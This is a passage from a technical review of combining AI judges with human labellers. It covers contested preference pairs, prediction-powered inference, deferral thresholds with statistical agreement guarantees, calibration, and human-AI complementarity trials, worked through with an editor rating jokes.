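AERO also discards pairs that look inherently ambiguous, roughly those where the reward models put either answer's chance of winning between 29% and 71%. A pair that the models predict will split people 60/40 therefore never reaches the oracle. Removing this filter made only a small difference, but the experiment couldn't show what the filter would do with human raters. The oracle was another reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question, so no pair could get conflicting labels.

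Whether to filter out contested pairs depends on what the editor wants from the model. If she only wants it to rank jokes, a vote on a 60/40 pair is a poor training label, because it goes against the majority 40% of the time. If she wants the model to predict 60% when about 60% of people prefer a joke, she needs labels on these pairs.

### Pairs that divide raters

Contested pairs are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

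The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. Some disagreements had more than one cause. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Aesthetic taste, often in creative writing, was a factor in 14% and 22%. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%.

Ordinary reward models barely reflect these splits. One model, trained on aggregated ratings, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points on a five-point scale between two answers when raters agreed, and 1.34 points when each answer had raters who strongly preferred it. When Zhang and colleagues used the size of the gap to separate contested pairs from agreed ones, ordinary reward models had an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

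Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority's didn't fix this, partly because each answer still gets only one score. The gap between two jokes' scores should be zero both when everyone finds them equally funny and when half the subscribers love one and half love the other.

Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model predict a mean and a variance for each answer's score. A rater's preference depends on the difference between two scores, one drawn from each answer's distribution. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, and one of more than 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose the average difference is zero. If its standard deviation is 0.3, about 90% of raters would call the answers tied. If its standard deviation is 3, about 31% would strongly prefer the first answer and 31% the second.

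This raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the model picked the preferred answer about as accurately as before. A version that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy. Both versions are still weak detectors of contested pairs. The researchers suggest using them to find these pairs, so that they can be removed or handled separately during training, which costs less than collecting several ratings for every pair.

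### Dividing the pairs between people and an AI

An AI can label most pairs cheaply, so the editor might pay people only for the rest. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict a reward model's performance from the mix of human and AI labels used to train it, then searched for the mix with the highest predicted performance. The chosen mixes gave better reward models than human labels alone or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

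In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have an AI label every pair and train a reward model on those labels. They use the distribution of the reward model's scores to find pairs that the AI probably mislabelled, have people correct those, and repeat the process.

"Mislabelled" is harder to define for matters of taste. If subscribers split 60/40 on two jokes and the AI has picked the more popular one, a random subscriber will "correct" it 40% of the time. The AI's decisiveness also doesn't indicate whether people disagree. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge declared a winner on 74% of the pairs people disagreed about and 73% of the pairs they agreed on.

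### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Now suppose the editor has 10,000 AI-written jokes and wants to know how often subscribers would laugh at them. She doesn't need to be right about any one joke. An AI can label all 10,000, but its average may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates this bias from a small random sample that people have also labelled:

estimate = AI average on the unlabelled jokes + average of (human label − AI label) on the sample.

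Suppose the AI calls 70% of the jokes funny. In a random sample of 200, it calls 74% funny, while subscribers laugh at 62%. The AI overestimates by 12 points on the sample, so the estimate for all the jokes is 70% minus 12 points, or 58%. This is lower than the subscribers' 62% because the AI calls more jokes funny in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample was funnier than average.

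The variance of the estimate is

Var(AI label)/N + Var(human label − AI label)/n,

where N is the number of jokes with only an AI label and n is the number with both. The first term is tiny when N is large. The second is small if the AI's labels follow people's reactions closely. If they don't, it can exceed the variance of the human average alone, and the AI labels do harm.

A tuned version avoids this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight λ:

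estimate = human average + λ × (AI average on the unlabelled jokes − AI average on the sample).

The estimate is again 58% with λ = 1, the subscribers' 62% with λ = 0, and 60% with λ = 0.5. With the best λ and a very large N, the estimate's variance is (1 − ρ²) times that of the human average, where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 human labels combined with the AI labels give as precise an estimate as 133 human labels alone. At a correlation of 0.9, they match 526.

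An older approach starts from the AI's error rates. Suppose the AI says "funny" in 90% of the cases where a subscriber laughs and 40% of those where she doesn't. If it says "funny" 70% of the time overall, subscribers must laugh 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than this method. It also shows that for yes-or-no labels, no standard method is more precise than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

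### Why a known 50/50 joke deserves more labels

The editor can often do better than a simple random sample by giving each joke its own chance π of going to a subscriber. When a joke is chosen, she multiplies the gap between its human and AI labels by 1/π, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The gap for a joke with a 10% chance therefore counts ten times, so a large gap on such a joke makes the estimate noisy.

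If r² is the expected squared gap for a joke and π is the chance of labelling it, that joke adds about r²/π to the noise. With a fixed number of labels, the total noise is smallest when r²/π² is the same for every joke, because otherwise she could lower it by moving some of the chance from one joke to another. So π should be proportional to r.

Let q be the share of subscribers who would laugh and f the AI's prediction. The expected squared gap for one random subscriber is then

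r² = q(1 − q) + (q − f)²,

the same sum as in the Brier score. The first term is disagreement, and it remains even if the AI knows the split exactly.

| Joke | Share who laugh | AI's prediction | r² | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI knows that it divides people | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The AI knows that it is popular | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.22 |
| It is popular, but the AI has no idea | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

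The editor should sample the first joke about 2.3 times as often as the second, even though the AI is perfectly informed about both. If the AI labels each joke only "funny" or "not funny", the ratio rises to 3.2.

For an average, the first and third jokes deserve equal attention, which is the opposite of the advice for training. This is because the label on a sampled joke stands in for reactions to many unrated jokes, and it is equally unpredictable in both cases. The editor can therefore choose jokes by the AI's total uncertainty, without separating disagreement from ignorance. Ranking by total uncertainty did no better than chance in Lail's test, but the aim there was to correct the predicted split on each item.

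Selective sampling helps less than one might expect from the ratio of 2.3. If half the jokes are known 50/50 splits, half are known 95/5 splits, and the editor has 1,000 labels for 10,000 jokes, she should have 14% of the first kind and 6% of the second labelled. This lowers the variance by 13% compared with labelling 10% of each.

### Sampling by the AI's confidence

The editor doesn't know r in advance. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, estimate it from the AI's stated confidence. They use a small model that predicts the AI's squared error at each level of confidence, and update it after every 50 or 100 human labels. A stated confidence of 0.8 only has to be associated with more or fewer errors than other values, so it doesn't have to mean an 80% chance of being right.

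The researchers tested this on politeness, political bias and attitudes to global warming, and report that it reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25% in each. When they estimated how hedging phrases affect the perceived politeness of online requests, their method made each human label worth 30% more than it would have been without the AI. Asking about random items and giving the AI labels full weight made each human label worth 17% less.

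That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing items well, because the weaker method had no tuned λ, and tuning alone would have prevented most of the harm. The case against using uncorrected AI labels is clearer. On the same task, their 90% confidence intervals contained the full dataset's answer only 52% of the time.

In these tests, the AI's stated confidence rose with its accuracy, whereas GPT-4-turbo's barely did on chatbot answers. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the method will predict about the same error for every item and sample almost at random. The editor would then gain nothing from selecting items this way, but her estimate would still be valid.

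### How many human labels can a judge save?

Developers often want an average of this kind for a new model, such as how often its answers are good. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. More AI labels don't help, because the saving depends on how well the judge's scores correlate with the true scores.

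Suppose, for example, that a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, and the judge's scores are also right 90% of the time. At best, the judge catches all ten bad answers and wrongly flags ten good ones, so half its warnings are false. The squared correlation is then 0.44, which makes 100 human labels worth 180. In this best case, with the judge as accurate as the model, the multiplier approaches two as both improve but never reaches it.

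The theorem applies to yes-or-no scores and to human labels on randomly chosen items, so it doesn't directly limit selective sampling. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

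Even a judge that usually agrees with people needs correction. If it agrees with them 85% of the time, it can still score one model up to 15 points too high and another up to 15 points too low. Without human labels, we can be certain that its scores rank two models correctly only if the models' true scores differ by more than 30 points.

Disagreement between people can impose a stricter limit on matters of taste, even with a perfect judge. Suppose 60% of subscribers laugh at the average joke, and this share varies between jokes with a standard deviation of 20 points. A single reaction to a random joke then has a variance of 0.24, of which differences between jokes account for only 0.04. An AI that knew every joke's exact share would therefore have a squared correlation of 0.04/0.24, or one sixth, with single reactions. With its help, 1,000 randomly placed human labels would be only as informative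 as 1,200 labels without it.

### Dividing a budget among several questions

The editor may want several averages at once, such as how often subscribers laugh at puns, at satire and at jokes about work. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to split a budget when human answers are noisy and the AI's usefulness varies between questions. The best number of labels for each question is proportional to

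√(w × A/c),

where w is the question's importance, c is the cost of one label, and A is the variance in human answers that remains after the best use of the AI's predictions. If A is 0.24 for puns and 0.06 for jokes about work, puns should get twice as many labels. If labels on puns also cost four times as much, the two should get the same number.

The method estimates A as the labels come in, so it doesn't need a separate pilot study. At each step it picks the question where another label might reduce the error most, with an extra allowance for questions whose A is still uncertain.

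Ye and colleagues tested the method on 68 survey tasks, including political opinions and economic experiments, with answers from people and from AI imitations of them. The AI answers didn't help on 38% of the tasks. Splitting the human labels equally gave an error 10–12% higher than the best possible split, while their method's error was 2–6% higher. So learning where to ask helped a little, but it gains almost nothing when the questions are about equally hard.

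### Using the same labels twice

Labels chosen for another purpose can give the editor a biased average. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, about 700 would go to the 50/50 jokes and 300 to the popular ones. Subscribers would laugh in about 64% of these ratings, although the true average for the collection is 72.5%. She can remove this bias by weighting each label by 1/π, so she has to record π, each joke's chance of being chosen.

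Weights can't repair a sample in which some jokes had no chance of being chosen. The routing rule of Singhal and colleagues never sends a prompt to the oracle when the reward models in the ensemble agree, so the labels it collects can't include cases where they all make the same mistake. An editor who collects training labels this way should spend part of her budget on randomly chosen jokes and use those to estimate averages and check calibration.

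## How can a deferral rule promise a given rate of agreement with people?

With a few hundred randomly chosen jokes labelled by people, the editor can set a confidence threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. For example, she can promise that when the AI judges a joke itself, it will agree with people at least 85% of the time. The AI's confidence doesn't have to be well calibrated, because she checks how often people agree with it above each threshold. If the confidence is a poor guide, the AI sends more jokes to people.

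### Testing thresholds in order

Jung and colleagues introduced a procedure of this kind for LLM judges. The editor chooses a target, say at most 15% disagreement, and an acceptable risk that the procedure fails, say 10%. She runs the AI on 500 labelled jokes and records its confidence and whether it matched the human label. Then she works down a list of thresholds, starting with the strictest. At each one she counts the n jokes above the threshold and the k disagreements among them, and calculates an upper bound on the real disagreement rate:

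R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ 0.1,

where Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n jokes if the real rate is R. If the real rate were above R⁺, she would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing so few disagreements. The threshold passes if R⁺ is at most 15%. She stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With fictional counts, the test might go like this:

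| Threshold | Jokes above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 6 | 6.0% | 10.3% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 20 | 10.0% | 13.3% | Pass |
| 0.75 | 300 | 36 | 12.0% | 14.8% | Pass |
| 0.70 | 350 | 47 | 13.4% | 16.1% | Fail |

The editor keeps 0.75, so the AI decides about 60% of jokes. At 0.70 the observed rate was still below 15%, but that could easily have been luck.

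The guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure. If she tried a hundred thresholds and kept the lowest one that passed, regardless of earlier failures, a bad threshold might well pass by chance. Under the stopping rule, she can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

The promise therefore contains two probabilities. The 85% is the average rate of agreement on new jokes that the AI decides, if they come from the same source as the labelled ones. The 90% is the chance that her sample of labelled jokes produces a threshold that achieves that rate. The promise doesn't cover any particular joke, or how many jokes the AI will decide.

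What "agreement" means also depends on how many people rated each item. Jung and colleagues use the majority's answer when several people rated an item. If only one person did, the promised rate is for agreement with that one person.

### Results with a cascade of models

Jung and colleagues combine this test with escalation. A cheap model judges each item first, and if its confidence is too low, the item goes to a stronger model. The system abstains only if the strongest model is also unsure. Each model gets its own threshold, tested on the labelled items that the earlier models escalated. With three models, each test can have a failure risk of at most 3.3%, which keeps the total within 10%.

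They used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, with Simulated Annotators as the confidence measure, and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Task | Target agreement | Items decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Mixed tasks, with ties allowed (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

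The success rates are almost exactly the promised 90%, in large part because of the upper bound. When the researchers used GPT-4-turbo alone on summaries and chose the lowest threshold with an *observed* disagreement rate below 10%, coverage was similar, at 57.7%, but only 47.5% of runs met the target.

The cascade also saved money. On chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the decisions. With an 80% target and one imitated rater per model, the cascade decided 77.6% of items for about a fifth of what it cost to have GPT-4-turbo judge everything. GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model in the cascade, missed the target when it judged every item, agreeing with people on 77.8% of them. The cascade reached the target by leaving out the hardest items.

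### A promise that holds only on average

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less strict test. Each correct decision above the confidence threshold subtracts α, the allowed rate of disagreement, from a total, and each wrong one adds 1 − α. The method keeps the lowest threshold at which the total is −1 or less. In the editor's example, the threshold of 0.70 failed the earlier test but passes this one. With α = 0.15, its 47 wrong decisions and 303 correct ones give a total of 47 × 0.85 − 303 × 0.15 = −5.5.

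The drawback is a weaker promise, which covers only the average over all the sets of labelled items that the editor might have drawn, not the set she has. With a 10% limit, the average disagreement in the experiments was between 9.7% and 9.9%. If the runs are spread evenly around that average, nearly half of them went over the limit.

Even the average promise can fail. Badshah and colleagues say it holds however good the judge is, but their proof treats a new item as interchangeable with the labelled items even after those items have determined the threshold. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of items whatever its confidence, and the limit is 10%. About 11% of the time, it will by chance be right on its ten most confident labelled items. The total then reaches −1, so a threshold passes and the judge starts deciding new items. Its error rate is 20% whenever the procedure lets it decide anything,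 so the average can't meet the 10% limit. The problem hardly showed in the experiments, which had 1,000 labelled items per run and judges whose confidence was informative.

Their confidence measure may be the more useful contribution. Like Wang and colleagues, they average the judge's probabilities over both orders of each pair, so a judge that gives 90% to whichever answer comes first ends up at 50%, and the item goes to a person. With a 10% limit, a 7-billion-parameter judge decided 43% of chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and a 70-billion-parameter one decided 58%. On MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, they decided 25% and 54%. With a 5% limit, the larger judge decided only 7% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

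The measure also picked out errors better than Simulated Annotators in all six comparisons. For a 14-billion-parameter judge on MT-Bench, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.60 for Simulated Annotators. But Badshah and colleagues counted the votes of five imitated raters, whereas Jung and colleagues averaged the raters' probabilities. Five votes on a two-way choice allow only three levels of confidence, which makes it harder to rank items.

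### When higher confidence doesn't mean more agreement

Two later papers report that Jung and colleagues' method often misses its target on other data. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that agreement with people doesn't always rise with the judge's confidence. They therefore train a small neural network to produce the confidence score. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example ratings. It learns to score items where the judge agreed with people higher than items where it didn't, by a margin that adapts during training.

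The table compares their score with Simulated Annotators in the same cascade of newer models, with a target of 85% agreement and a promised success rate of 90%.

| Dataset | Items decided, Simulated → learned | Runs that met the target, Simulated → learned |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% → 38.4% | 90.8% → 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% → 56.4% | 90.2% → 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% → 47.6% | 73.6% → 79.2% |
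| HH-RLHF | 31.0% → 36.9% | 46.9% → 51.6% |

The learned score helped in every case, but agreement still fell short of the promised rate on TL;DR and on HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot answers that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. In a second cascade, agreement fell below the promised 90% on all four datasets. The method also requires more computation. The researchers generated about 3,000 training examples per dataset, and if the method uses every subset of each of five raters' five examples, it needs 155 queries per item, compared with five for Simulated Annotators.

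Jin and colleagues attribute the missed targets to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement. That can't fully explain them, because the stopping argument above holds for any list of thresholds fixed in advance. If confidence is a poor guide, the search should stop early, which reduces coverage without breaking the promise. The way researchers count successes might explain part of the shortfall. If the test sample is as small as the labelled sample, a rule that meets its target in exactly 90% of runs would appear to meet it in only about 82%, because of noise in the test. Researchers may also count runs in which the system decides nothing as failures. Jung and colleagues seem to do so in one comparison, where a method with zero coverage has a success rate of zero.

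### Choosing among many candidates

The methods so far compare two answers, but an editor may want the AI to pick the best of twenty captions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, show that confidence becomes a worse guide to agreement with people as the number of candidates grows. They measured agreement at 20 confidence thresholds and counted how often a stricter threshold had lower agreement than a looser one. This should never happen if confidence is a good guide, and would happen about half the time if it were useless. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, it happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates, 24% with ten and 34% with twenty. For Llama-3-8B on chatbot answers with twenty candidates, it happened in 46%.

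One reason is that the judge has to divide its probability among more options. A confidence of 0.3 might mean that one caption stands out from nineteen weak ones, or that three captions are almost tied.

Li and colleagues therefore split the decision into two stages. The first makes a shortlist, which has three candidates if the human favourite is among the judge's top three for 90% of the labelled items. The second measures the lead of the judge's pick over the runner-up on the shortlist, and tests thresholds for that lead as Jung and colleagues do. If each stage is right 90% of the time, the promised rate of agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This also assumes that the favourite is at least as likely to be on the shortlist for items the AI decides as for items in general. With the split, a stricter threshold lowered agreement in at most 8% of comparisons in either stage.

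On summaries with ten candidates, the two-stage method reportedly let Qwen2.5-72B decide 64% of items and met the 81% agreement target in 95.8% of runs. The best one-stage version decided 50% and met the target in 72.6% of runs. But some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The two-stage method agreed with people on 88% of the items it decided, or 56% of all items, while the same judge agreed on only 52% when it answered everything. Deferring items can't increase the number on which the judge agrees with people, so either the method sometimes changes the judge's pick, which the paper's description doesn't suggest, or the figures contain a mistake.

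A one-stage result reported for Llama-3-8B is impossible. Its average agreement was 77%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, yet it supposedly reached 81% in more than half of them. The size of the improvement depends on these numbers, but the finding that confidence gets worse with more candidates does not.

The method also assumes that each item has a single human favourite. With twenty captions, several may be about equally popular, and the favourite then depends on who rated them.

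### Sets of labels instead of one answer

The shortlist is an example of *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that return a set of labels guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. In a common version, the editor looks up the probability the AI gave the human label on each labelled item. For a 90% guarantee, she finds the cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities reach or exceed. The set for a new item contains every label whose probability is at least the cut-off.

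Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) show in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* that when sets are fitted to voted labels, the promise applies only to the voted label, and the voters' individual answers fall outside the set too often. In their test on photographs of skin conditions, which dermatologists often disagree about, these sets were supposed to contain the experts' labels 72% of the time but fell short by 10% on average.

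Suppose half the jokes are funny to 95% of subscribers and the other half to 60%, and the AI predicts these percentages exactly. A large panel's voted label is then always "funny", and the AI gives it a probability of 0.95 or 0.6. For a 90% promise the cut-off is 0.6, so every set contains only "funny". These sets contain the voted label every time but a random subscriber's answer only 77.5% of the time.

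Stutz and colleagues instead draw several labels for each item, in proportion to the experts' votes, and fit the cut-off to those labels. On the jokes, this lowers the cut-off to 0.4. The set for a contested joke then contains both "funny" and "not funny", and the sets cover 97.5% of subscribers' answers. Such a set reflects the disagreement accurately, but the editor learns from it only that the joke divides people.

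Using several labels per item makes the result more stable but weakens the guarantee. If the editor aims for 90% agreement, the theory guarantees only 80%. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a version that guarantees the full 90%.

### The ceiling set by people

The same jokes show why even a perfect judge has to hand over many cases. If the editor compares its answers with one random subscriber per joke, it agrees 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 77.5% of the time. To reach 85%, it has to leave out contested jokes until

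(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5f × 0.6)/(0.5 + 0.5f) = 0.85,

where f is the share of the 60/40 jokes that it still decides. The solution is f = 0.4, so it decides 70% of all jokes. With a 90% target it decides 58%, and with a 95% target exactly half. Above 95%, it can't decide any.

The ceiling depends on how many people supply each label, because a larger panel is more likely to produce the pool's majority view.

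| Human label | Perfect judge's agreement on all jokes | Jokes it can decide at an 85% target |
|---|---|---|
| One random subscriber | 77.5% | 70% |
| Majority of three | 82.0% | 85% |
| Majority of five | 84.1% | 94% |
| Majority of a hundred | About 99% | 100% |

The judge and the jokes are the same in every row, so a coverage figure means little without knowing how many raters produced each label. The two coverage figures in Jung and colleagues' experiments aren't directly comparable because each summary had several raters and each chatbot answer had one.

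With the 85% target and one subscriber per label, the perfect judge hands over only 60/40 jokes. Asking one more subscriber doesn't settle them, because her answer matches another random subscriber's 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI's. If the editor accepts that subscriber's answer as the verdict, agreement over all the jokes is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 52% = 75.1%, which is lower than the 77.5% without deferral. Agreement with the majority's view falls from 100% to 88%. A stronger model can't help either, since the first one already gives the correct split.

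Real judges also hand over jokes that people agree about but the AI doesn't understand, and a human answer is valuable for those. The editor can find out which kind she has by having two people rate each joke in a sample of those the AI handed over. Two random subscribers agree about 90% of the time on 95/5 jokes, far more often than on 60/40 ones. If the raters mostly agree with each other, the AI is missing something that people can supply. If they don't, she could decide herself whether to print the joke, or report the split.

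### New material, subgroups and new readers

The promise applies only to new jokes from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose the newsletter starts covering politics, and the share of 60/40 jokes rises from half to 80%. If the perfect judge still decides all the 95/5 jokes and 40% of the 60/40 jokes, its agreement with people on the jokes it decides falls from 85% to 73%, even though its estimate of every split is still correct.

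Jung and colleagues tested one change of this kind. They set the thresholds using answers from some chatbots, then had the system judge answers from others. The system still met its target in at least 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the main experiment. This is reassuring for a developer who wants to evaluate a new model, but the questions and human ratings came from the same dataset as before, so the test gives little evidence about a new subject or audience.

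Within the same source, the promise covers only the average, so the AI may still disagree often with a particular group. The editor could test thresholds separately for each group, but she would need labels from each. Even if the AI never disagrees with a group, she needs 15 labelled jokes above the threshold to show that the disagreement rate is at most 15%. If she wants the promises for twenty groups to all hold at once with 90% probability, she needs at least 33 per group.

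The readership can change too. If new subscribers reduce the share of pun lovers from 50% to 30%, the share of readers who laugh at a typical pun falls from 60% to 48%. An AI that calls such puns "funny" will be as confident as before, but it will disagree with most readers. The editor can't detect this from the old labels, so she has to collect new ratings from current subscribers and test the thresholds again.

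## How does poor calibration distort deferral in practice?

If an AI is overconfident but still more confident on the items it judges more reliably, it is enough to raise the confidence threshold below which items go to a human labeller. But if its confidence ranks the items in the wrong order, no threshold will pick out the ones that need a human.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose an AI judges 1,000 jokes with a stated confidence of 0.9 on each, but people agree with only 70% of its judgements. Each error carries a loss of 1, each human label carries a loss of 0.2, and the editor takes the human label as final. Under Chow's rule, the AI decides any joke on which its confidence is above 0.8, so it decides all of them. The editor expects 100 errors but gets 300, for a total loss of 300. Deferring every joke to a human would have given a total loss of 200.

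This assumes the human label is always right. If reviewers were wrong on 10% of jokes, deferring every joke would cost 200 + 100 = 300, and the editor would gain nothing by asking them.

In practice, an AI's confidence varies between items. Suppose it is 0.95 on half the jokes and 0.85 on the other half, so the average is still 0.9. People agree with the AI on 85% of the jokes in one half and 55% in the other, which keeps average agreement at 70%. How much the editor can save depends on whether the AI is more confident in the half where people agree with it more often.

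| | Right order | No relation | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement at confidence 0.95 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Agreement at confidence 0.85 | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Cost of accepting every joke | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Cost of deferring only the jokes at 0.85 | 175 | 250 | 325 |
| Cost of deferring every joke | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

When the AI's confidence ranks the jokes correctly, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the cost from 300 to 175, even though the AI remains just as overconfident. When confidence is unrelated to agreement, each deferral saves 0.1 on average whichever joke the editor picks, so she can't do better than deferring everything. Recalibration would then set every confidence to 0.7 and reduce the ECE to zero, but the lowest possible cost would still be 200.

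When the order is reversed, deferring the less confident half is worse than deferring nothing. Lail's judge came close to this on the dice, where it was most confident when it had no information. An editor who noticed the reversal could defer the jokes at 0.95 instead and pay 175. She would need labelled jokes to notice it, because the ECE is 0.20 in all three cases. The AUROC differs between them because it depends only on the order.

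### Contested items that never reach a person

On subjective tasks, a model fitted to voted labels tends to be too confident about contested items, so it decides them itself instead of deferring to a human. Suppose 500 jokes are each funny to 95% of subscribers and another 500 to 60%, and the AI calls every joke funny with a confidence of 0.97. The editor decides what gets printed, and her taste resembles a random subscriber's. Each verdict she disagrees with but doesn't review counts as a loss of 1, and each review as a loss of 0.2. She would disagree with the AI on about 25 of the popular jokes and 200 of the contested ones, so accepting every verdict gives a loss of 225. Reviewing only the contested jokes would reduce it to 25 + 100 = 125. But the AI gives both kinds the same confidence, so she can only review all of them, for a loss of 200, or a random selection.

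If she wanted the majority's view instead, the AI would be right about every joke and should judge them all itself. Its confidence is a problem only if individual reactions matter.

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overconfidence on cyberbullying severity in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*. Their main test used 9,553 abusive Instagram comments, each rated by five people. All five chose the same severity for only 4.1% of comments, although they had a rubric with examples.

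The researchers trained one version of a model on majority labels and another on the raters' vote shares. Their F1 scores for predicting the majority label were almost equal, at 0.685 and 0.696, so a developer who compared only those scores would have had little reason to prefer either version. But the squared error between the predictions and the raters' vote shares was 0.294 for the first version and 0.155 for the second.

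Much of the first model's error was overconfidence. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels lowered the error to 0.182. That is about half of the possible improvement, because even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.069 due to noise from having only five raters. A more flexible correction fitted to the raters' votes reached 0.144, and combining that correction with training on vote shares reached 0.137. Temperature scaling achieved 27% of the possible improvement on a second dataset about abuse and 63% on one about irony.

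These corrections may do little for deferral. With two labels, temperature scaling never changes how items rank by confidence, and with three it changes the ranking only somewhat. A team that reviews the 10% of comments with the lowest confidence would see mostly the same comments before and after scaling. Bisharat and colleagues also looked at whether a model's confidence could decide which comments go to moderators, and report that confidence doesn't track human disagreement.

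Softer predictions can also cause a deferral rule to send some of the easiest comments to a moderator. Models trained on vote shares rarely predict near-certainty, so their predictions can be uncertain even for a comment that all five raters judged the same way. The models' errors were largest on these unanimous comments, at 0.32 to 0.34, and smallest on comments with a 3–2 split, at 0.06 to 0.07.

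### Two trials with answer keys

Two trials compared an AI working alone with an AI that deferred to people. Both used questions with right answers. In such a trial, the improvement in accuracy from deferral is

share of items deferred × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them).

As in learning to defer, what counts is whether people do better than the AI on the deferred items.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind. Their AI searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common answer as its confidence, which was fairly well calibrated. Online workers checked the same sentences, giving each sentence an average of 5.5 ratings.

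The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the workers' majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5%, while the workers' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Deferring those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When workers could also see the AI's search results and quotations from the sources, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

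Whether deferral was worth the money depends on the price of a panel's verdict. If each verdict cost 0.2 times as much as an error, the 280 verdicts would have cost as much as 56 errors. Deferral without the evidence prevented only about 30 errors, so it would have cost more than it saved. With the evidence, it prevented about 67, enough to cover the price of the verdicts.

The figures may be slightly optimistic. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among the best on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Workers from earlier rounds could also take part in the round with evidence, so some of the second improvement may come from practice.

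In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people questions that tested knowledge, logic, reading of long texts, fact-finding and deception detection. On 952 test questions from eight sources, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of three people was right 49.9% of the time. Deferral raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers.

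Deferral could have helped on only the 8.9% of questions where the AI was wrong and the people were right. Perfect deferral would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but actual deferral achieved only about a twentieth of that improvement. Xu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the AI's confidence, which had a similar distribution on right and wrong answers. Overconfidence alone can't explain it, because the researchers had already recalibrated the confidence and fitted separate thresholds for different groups of tasks.

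The AI's confidence was still somewhat informative. The researchers picked out the questions from each source on which the AI was least confident, and its accuracy on those was only 37.7%. But people did even worse on them.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
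| People, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 28.4% |
| AI with deferral, all items | 89.3% | 69.3% |

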